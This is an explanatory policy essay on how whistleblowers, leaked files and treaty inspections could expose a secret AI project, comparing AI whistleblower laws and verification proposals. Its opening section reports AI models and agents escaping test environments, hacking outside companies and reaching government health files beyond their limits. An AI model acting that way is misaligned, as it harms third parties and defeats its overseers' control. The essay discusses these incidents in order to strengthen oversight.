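Google said the intrusions had caused no harm and did not warrant disclosure. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its security. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to look, and these three had not. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said the companies had been told. Google also said the model stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real system, which would be reassuring if the public had more than Google's word for it.

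It is unclear who told the newspaper. People at Google, Irregular and the three companies all knew. A reporter might also have guessed, because Irregular had been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google was one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

A company that has admitted one incident may not have disclosed others. On 16 September OpenAI released a new framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of models misbehaving. At about the same time, it revealed that its agents had hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes free software, in May. That was two months before the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted in July.

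Governments can also depend on a company choosing to tell them about an incident. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, an OpenAI model due for public release in October, is a closer parallel to a secret project because it happened entirely inside the company, so no hacked company could have raised the alarm. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release over safety concerns, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its set limits. Somebody with access to those results must have passed them on, but the source could have been a worried engineer or an executive with permission to brief the press.

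### What the law protects

California and the European Union have rules in force that protect people who report on AI companies, and the US Congress is considering a bill. The table compares California's SB 53 (as published on FindLaw), the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) and the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
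|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | Court orders against retaliation, damages and legal fees |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and managers | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | A ban on retaliation, with compensation through national courts |
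| US bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, and developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the state. For the first time in California, it also protects some employees who warn of dangers that break no law. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts may have to decide which employees count as dealing with critical safety incidents. The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. The San Francisco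 Public Press reports that early drafts did include them.

The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

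The Gemini intrusions show how much this leaves out. They caused no reported harm, so Google probably had no duty under SB 53 to report them. It is also unclear from public information whether the law applied to Google at the time. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI, though others may have passed that threshold since.

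A Google employee who told the attorney general might still have been protected by an older California law. That law covers any employee who reports suspected illegality to a government agency, and breaking into another company's computers is normally illegal. Neither that law nor SB 53 would have protected an employee who told the Wall Street Journal. Irregular's staff, who knew about the intrusions before Google did, would have had less protection than Google's, because SB 53 does not shield employees of firms that test models for developers from retaliation.

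If an employee who qualifies shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule would make cases like the OpenAI executive's easier to prove, although a child-safety complaint would rarely meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. A lawsuit is a greater deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 and which LawAI calls meagre for businesses with revenue above $500 million.

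A protected warning may also achieve little. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and companies send their incident reports to a state emergency office that may not publish them. The government could therefore learn of a danger without the public hearing about it.

### The European channel

The European rules cover more people than SB 53 does. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission opened a reporting channel at its AI Office at the end of November 2025. The office supervises the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. Anyone with a professional connection to a company it supervises can send it a report and documents. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can stay anonymous, even when answering the office's questions through a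 secure inbox.

Legal protection came later, in August 2026, when Article 87 of the AI Act took effect. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. For the tool's first eight months, people could report such a breach in confidence but could not rely on the directive if their employer found out. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be slow to put the new protection into practice.

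The directive also protects people who go to the press if they reported a breach officially and nobody took suitable action in time, or if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 and the American bill contain no such provision. An engineer in California could probably use the AI Office's channel if their employer offers its models in Europe, but it is much less clear that a European court could help them if the employer fired them.

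### The American bill

The bill in Congress would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" even if fewer than 50 people might be killed or hurt. Employees could not sign away their rights under it, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's would not prevent them from reporting to a regulator. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to journalists.

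Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Since then, 22 organisations have sent a letter of support to the committee responsible for the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as new in the amendment.

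A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, and the House passed its own version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

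The Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, but the new Congress does not sit until January, and any bill the present one has not passed by then must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers pressed in November for new controls on chip exports in the year-end defence bill. That bill may therefore still have been a way to pass the whistleblower amendment. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would turn state safety laws for the most powerful models, including California's, into federal rules. In mid-September it was waiting for a committee hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

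### Classified work and foreign states

These rules help people report a company to a government that may want to stop what the company is doing. But in a covert AI project, one hidden from other states or from inspectors, the government may be the employer or the customer.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An American project could break a promise to another country without breaking any American law, and an engineer who warned of the danger could not then rely on SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk.

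The federal bill protects only a "lawful act". An engineer on a classified contract could perhaps tell a regulator in general terms that the company was ignoring a danger. But giving classified details to an official not authorised to receive them could be a crime, which the bill would not protect.

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so someone working on one would have no breach of the act to report. The same article, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a secret laboratory might claim that exemption. The whistleblower directive also leaves national laws on classified information in place.

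The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most American civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. It does not protect those who reveal classified information to the public, and it excludes the intelligence agencies. Staff and contractors at those agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct, and through that office to the intelligence committees of Congress. Federal law forbids reprisals against people who use this route, but courts rarely question a decision to withdraw the security clearance they need to do their jobs.

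This route could work well if officials were hiding a project from their superiors or from Congress. But if the president had ordered it and the committees had approved it, the engineer would be reporting it to people who already knew.

Going outside the official route is a crime. Prosecutors can use the Espionage Act of 1917 against anyone who gives national defence secrets to a person not entitled to receive them, including a journalist, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. Giving such secrets to a foreign government to help it can bring life imprisonment or, in some circumstances, death. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public interest defence either. Israel, which imprisoned Vanunu for what he told a newspaper, is not unusual among democracies in criminalising such disclosures.

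In China, supplying state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or the death penalty in the gravest cases. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover other documents and data related to national security, so an engineer could break it by passing on a file not marked secret. An engineer who told a foreign government or an international inspector about a covert AI project would risk these penalties even if the project broke an international agreement.

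Where the law gives no protection, an insider may have to rely on anonymity. A secure inbox like the AI Office's can hide a sender's name, but the contents of a report may still identify them. If only six people have seen a test result, their employer can question all six. The sender could leave out identifying details, but an outsider may need those details to check the claim.

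## Whether insiders or stolen files would expose a secret AI project

The secrecy laws that silence people on classified work would also silence the staff of a covert AI project. Governments that agreed to limit AI would therefore need some other way to hear from insiders in each other's countries. Since 2024 several groups of researchers have published plans for verifying that governments keep to such an agreement, and all the plans rely partly on people who are willing to talk.

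### What the proposals ask of insiders

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using insiders to expose secret AI projects. It lists whistleblowers among the methods a government could use without the suspected country's consent, alongside satellites, power monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. The government would offer insiders money, legal help and a secure way to make contact. The authors expect a determined state to respond by keeping its project small and blocking employees' messages, so they also suggest regular in-person interviews.

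In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the violator is a well-resourced state. They propose guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand intense surveillance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a channel might work. Encrypted messages do not protect people if the state has tampered with their computer or a camera can see their screen. So the inspected country would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit could last the same amount of time, so that staying longer would not give a whistleblower away. Employees could use a computer there to read what their employer had declared about their work, while a minder from each side stayed in the room but could not see the screen. Even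 an engineer who knew of no violation might notice that a declaration was wrong.

Whistleblowing is one of six layers of checks in this plan. Two others also depend largely on people: interviews, in which an employee might accidentally reveal something, and spying by national intelligence agencies. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power.

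*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The draft bans large training runs and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Article X protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a violation, along with their families. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports, makes retaliation a breach of the treaty and commits member states to offering asylum.

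A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

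In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how to check a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Researchers can test many ideas on very few chips, which makes such a ban harder to check. He lists 28 measures, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and puts whistleblowers first among the eight. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find such projects.

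### How much evidence supports the ratings

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of whistleblower programmes and interviews as "high", and say governments could have them working in less than a year. On their scale, "high" means only that there is no major technical obstacle. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and say they have low confidence in most of their ratings. Even if governments could set up a programme quickly, the rating doesn't show whether anyone would use it. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but describe their effectiveness as "unclear" because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

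The most often cited precedent is the reward programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three whistleblowers who revealed that Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. This is good evidence that money brings out insiders when their government supports them, but a government running a covert project would be hunting for them. The rewards are also set at 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, and a state caught breaking a treaty may never pay a fine.

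Scher and colleagues offer closer precedents for asylum. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. These laws show that a government will take such people in, but not how many secret programmes those people exposed.

The challenge inspections follow the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a short-notice inspection and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has used this power.

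Five proposals recommend whistleblowers, but they share authors and ideas, so they are not five separate judgements. Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote three of them, Peter Barnett co-wrote two, and Wasil and his co-authors credit Mauricio Baker with the idea of regular interviews. Baker and colleagues describe all six layers as largely independent, but a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies.

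### How many people would know

Iraq's long silence about its calutrons suggested that the yearly chance of any one person exposing the programme was below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the leak formula gives a secret AI project with 500 staff, working for two years, only a small chance of exposure:

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^(500 × 2) ≈ 3 per cent

This is probably too low, because most people on an AI team know roughly what they are building. If only a thousand people in Iraq knew enough to talk, the limit for Iraq is 3 in 10,000, and at that rate the AI project's chance of exposure rises to 26 per cent. The true Iraqi rate could have been lower than either limit, though, since nobody is known to have talked.

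The table also includes an invented rate of 3 in 1,000 for staff who are frightened by their work and have a safe way to report it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors to Google's Gemini, and the other real headcounts come from Scher and colleagues.

| People who know | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people directing AI systems (invented) | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
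| 199 authors of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model | 1% | 11% | 70% |
| 500 staff | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,254 contributors to Gemini | 7% | 53% | Over 99% |
| About 5,000 researchers at the leading companies | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |

*Chance of at least one exposing leak in two years*

At the middle rate, a project the size of DeepSeek's would probably stay secret for two years, and one that employed everyone at the leading companies almost certainly would not. The formula unrealistically assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak. An alarming test result might push several people to speak in the same week, and one arrest might deter everyone else from speaking.

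Automation would move a project towards the top of the table. Even if AI systems do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They suggest requiring these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could train that behaviour out of its systems, but whoever did the training could talk. Scher and Thiergart tentatively estimate that it could take anywhere from one year to a hundred before anyone can make AI systems reliably refuse to break treaties.

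Counting researchers also leaves out the builders, guards, suppliers and accountants who would see part of the project. People in these jobs knew too little to expose Iraq's calutrons, but the draft treaty would make their evidence far more useful. It bans any sizeable cluster outside a monitored building, so a technician who had installed a thousand chips in an unlisted warehouse would have seen a violation, even without knowing what the chips were for.

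Hiding the project better could create more witnesses. A state might put a data centre under water to escape satellites, but few companies know how to build one. It would also need specialists in hardware security to fool monitoring devices. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 such specialists, including graduate students, so inspectors might be able to approach most of the leading ones.

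### Whether they would talk

Scher and colleagues argue that people working on a secret violation may be afraid of the technology themselves. This would be a stronger motive than most nuclear insiders had. An engineer could help build a bomb believing that it would protect the country and that nobody would ever use it, but one who thinks a superintelligent AI would kill everyone has a reason to stop it wherever it is built, including in their own country. Some people in the industry do have such fears, as shown by the 2024 letter about the right to warn, which current and former employees signed.

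But a government would staff a secret project with people who did not share that fear, or who were more afraid that a rival country was doing the same work, rather than with a random sample of the industry. It could pay them well, keep them under surveillance and threaten their families. A valued AI researcher might also have millions of dollars to lose, while Vanunu was already out of a job when he left Israel.

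Making the research illegal would reduce it, but would probably also make the remaining insiders less likely to report it. Scher guesses that worldwide effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The people who quit would probably include many of those most likely to report a violation. Those who carried on would be more committed, and would have to admit to a crime to expose the project. Article X forbids criminal action in retaliation for a report, but that may not protect insiders from prosecution for having done the work.

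A ban would also leave skilled people unemployed, and a covert project could hire them. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. They also want governments to track where people who used to do restricted research now work. Such tracking matters because Baker's office visits would reach only employees the state acknowledges. To find the others, someone would first have to notice that a well-known researcher had no convincing job.

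### What could confirm a tip

After the exile group named Natanz, analysts could buy pictures of the site, and inspectors later collected uranium dust from its surfaces. A tip about a secret AI project could also lead analysts to a building, but they would find it much harder to establish what the building was for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that outside observation can show roughly how much a state is investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing.

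The table lists the main kinds of physical and digital evidence. Several of the evasion methods come from Wasil and colleagues, and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Evidence | What it could show | How a state might defeat it | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Somebody bought more chips than the state declared | Shell companies, chips made at home, older chips | Years for sales records, though the chips can move within days |
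| Power and heat | A building uses enough electricity for a cluster | Small sites, a site inside a power station, heat pumped into water | While the chips run, plus any old bills and images |
| Logs and code | What the chips computed | Deleting or rewriting them | Minutes, unless a copy survives |
| Model weights | What the finished system can do | Deleting or moving them | Minutes, unless a copy survives |
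| Notes and messages | Who ordered the work, and why | Destroying them | Possibly years, because people keep copies |

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips and software can run the system.

Chips are the best place to start because very few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. If inspectors had a register of all chips, they could check whether a company named in a tip had bought any that later went missing.

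Power is less reliable evidence. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a state could hide a cluster of this size in an existing one. It could also link several clusters to train a single model. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. On that trend, chips made two years later would need about 2.3 megawatts for the same work.

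Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. So getting the address from an insider may be the only practical way to begin looking for a small site.

None of this evidence lasts as well as uranium dust. The IAEA found particles at Varamin sixteen years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings. A data centre that has lost its chips still has its cables and cooling pipes, but these do not show what anyone computed there. Deleting files is also much faster than moving machinery. Iraq had to move its calutron equipment by lorry, which gave inspectors a chance to photograph it, but an operator with encrypted disks only has to destroy the key. Under the draft treaty, officials could search vehicles leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours before the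 inspection, which might stop somebody from removing the chips but not from erasing the disks.

A secret AI project's documents may survive against its managers' wishes. Scher notes that research is difficult and people benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find a paper trail. The 1991 seizure in Baghdad succeeded for a similar reason, although those records were printed reports that officials had to move by hand.

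Model weights are the closest equivalent to a uranium sample, because inspectors could test what the model can do. But an insider might not be allowed to supply them. Baker and colleagues suggest rules for protected whistleblowing that would exclude copying models, data or code onto ordinary computers, in order to protect trade secrets. A stolen copy of a dangerous model would also be dangerous, much as the warhead designs in Iran's archive were. It would be safer for the insider to tell inspectors where the weights were so that they could test them there, if they arrived in time.

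Inspectors might also notice the results of secret work. If a country's public AI systems suddenly improved while everyone was supposed to have stopped, inspectors would have reason to investigate. They would not see this sign if the state never let outsiders use the new model. Scher and Thiergart note that outsiders might detect wide economic or military use, but would struggle to detect a model that the state used only for AI research or hacking.

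### Files that anyone could generate

The size of Iran's nuclear archive was one of the best reasons to believe it was authentic, because so many pages would have been hard to forge. Language models weaken this argument because they can produce thousands of pages in a consistent style, with matching names and dates. Other AI systems can produce photographs and video. A forger today could also use software to check every name against public records, which would have caught the error in the Niger letters, where the foreign minister named had already left office.

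Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convincing set of files turns up 20 per cent of the time when a secret project exists. If forgers could produce an equally convincing set only 1 per cent of the time when there was no project, the files would raise an analyst's estimate that a project exists from 5 per cent to 51 per cent. If better tools raised the forgers' rate to 10 per cent, the same files would raise the estimate to only about 10 per cent. Easier forgery would also make it more believable when a guilty government calls real files fake. Iran has dismissed three sets of papers about its nuclear work as forgeries.

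The tests that worked best in the nuclear cases would still work. Better software would not have helped a forger work out the layout inside al-Kibar, which was visible in satellite images only after the bombing. Analysts would need to rely less on whether files looked right and more on whether they contained facts that only an insider could have known and that somebody could check later.

Cryptography could help show where a leaked file came from. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Scher suggests that companies could keep a signed record of their code for later audit. If each company deposited the hashes of its files every month, inspectors could calculate the hash of a leaked file and look for a match. A match would prove that the company had the file by the date of the deposit, even if nobody would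 say who leaked it. The method would work for a declared company that lied about what it was doing, but not for a project that was secret from the start, because it would deposit no hashes.

Inspectors could also test AI files in a way they can't test a drawing of a warhead, by running the model's weights to see whether they perform the task. If the leak includes the training code, the data and saved copies from different stages, inspectors could repeat part of the training and see whether they got a similar result. A forger would need an equally capable model to pass the first test, and would have to do a lot of real computing to pass the second. But an accuser could take a model from a company, or from its own laboratories, and claim to have stolen it from a rival state. The tests would show that the model existed, but inspectors would still need purchase records or witnesses to prove who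 had trained it.

### Months instead of years

The genuine nuclear programmes were publicly exposed between two and 29 years after the secret work began, with a median of ten years. Governments often knew sooner, but they still needed time to act. The IAEA's director general visited Natanz about eight months after his agency learned where it was, and Israel bombed al-Kibar six months after identifying the reactor.

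A training run could be over before then. The draft treaty would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to do that many, on fairly optimistic assumptions. If larger clusters are equally efficient, the time to reach the limit is roughly

days = 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would therefore pass the limit in about 12 days, and one with 5,000 chips in just over two days. The limit is deliberately low. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 applies, 5,000 chips would need nearly eight months. Splitting them between sites might make the work less efficient. If that added 30 per cent to the time, Scher and Thiergart's example, the run would take about ten months.

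Better methods keep shortening these times. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year. At that pace, a model that needed 10,000 chips when a project began would need about 1,100 two years later. A ban on research would slow this if people obeyed it. Without a ban, two years is a long time for a secret to last. Scher and his co-authors on the draft treaty estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

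But the violator would first have to obtain chips and prepare a building, which could take much longer than the training. Outsiders would have a better chance of stopping the project then. The most useful early witness might therefore be a buyer or an electrician, who may not be afraid of superintelligence and may never have heard of the treaty. If a researcher speaks up after training ends, inspectors can seize the chips, but they cannot be sure of finding every copy of the model.

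### Relying more on people

AI may well make human sources more valuable. As files become easier to fake and records easier to erase, investigators gain more from a person whose identity they can check and whom they can question for weeks. Some research is also too small for technical monitoring. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the methods behind two leading models were developed using less than eight H100s' worth of computing power. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters of that size, so a colleague of the researchers may be the only person able to report such work.

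AI could also make human sources harder to reach. A state could use it to read every employee's messages, which once took large numbers of secret police. A familiar face on a video call may no longer prove who is speaking, which is another reason to prefer Baker's in-person meetings.

More monitoring would also give governments more to quarrel about. Rewards might tempt people to make false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that inspectors can independently confirm. They also worry that honest operators might fail an audit. If inspectors estimate a data centre's work from its power use and assume that its chips are very efficient, a less efficient operator would seem to have done computing that it could not account for.

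Even accurate monitoring would produce many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose that one of the world's 500 or so large data centres is breaking the rules, and that a test catches violators 90 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent sites. The test would flag about ten innocent data centres, and each alarm would have only an 8 per cent chance of being right. Each alarm could lead to a demand to enter a site that a government considers sensitive. After Israel's attack in 2025, Iran accused the IAEA of having prepared the way for it, and a country that let in AI inspectors might fear that their work would also help an attacker.

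These disputes are a reason to choose monitoring methods carefully, but they do not show that governments would get along better without monitoring. They would still suspect each other and would have fewer ways to check whether they were right. Scher regards whistleblowing as one of the least invasive measures and thinks governments would find it hard to misuse. Paid informers could be an exception in a country that already uses them against dissidents.

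### An exile group's claim about a hidden data centre

Suppose the draft treaty is in force, and an exile group says at a press conference that its home country's government has hidden 5,000 H100s beneath a frozen-food warehouse outside a town and has been training a banned model there for six months. The group names the town and the company that bought the chips, and says its source is an electrician.

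Investigators should separate what an electrician could know from what someone else must have added to the account. An electrician could know the address, the size of the power supply and perhaps the number of racks, but probably not what the chips were training. The group at the Natanz press conference also identified the site correctly but was vague about its purpose.

Analysts could quickly check the claim against satellite images from earlier years. Digging out a basement for 5,000 chips would leave excavated earth and bring lorries, and the chips would need about 6 megawatts of power. If the ground had lain undisturbed for ten years and no adequate power line reached the building, the claim would probably be false, as it was at Lavizan-3. A large new substation would make the claim more likely but not certain, because frozen food also needs cooling and electricity. Analysts would therefore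 have to compare the warehouse with others of its size.

The chips might provide better evidence. Inspectors could ask manufacturers and distributors what the named company had bought, then look for those chips in the register. If 5,000 were missing, this would independently support the claim, unless the exiles had got the company's name from the same records.

An inspection would require the Council's approval. If the host government sat on the Council and refused, other countries would have to decide how strongly the refusal suggested a violation, knowing that innocent governments also dislike foreign inspectors. If inspectors got in and found racks of unregistered chips, they would have proved a violation, whatever the chips had been used for. If they found empty racks and a 6-megawatt power supply, they would be in roughly the same position as the first team at Tarmiya, with a building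 that did not fit its official explanation. They could then interview the maintenance staff separately and ask what had stood in the hall.

If they found only frozen food and an ordinary power supply, they could dismiss the claim about that warehouse, but they couldn't rule out a secret project elsewhere. The government might have divided the chips among 20 buildings, each using about 0.3 megawatts, and the electrician might have worked in a different one.

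Finding the chips would not prove that anyone had trained a banned model. To prove it, inspectors would need logs, weights or testimony from a member of the research team, and the operators would have had at least a day to erase the disks. If a researcher then came forward and confirmed the training, inspectors would most urgently need to find out who else had a copy of the model.
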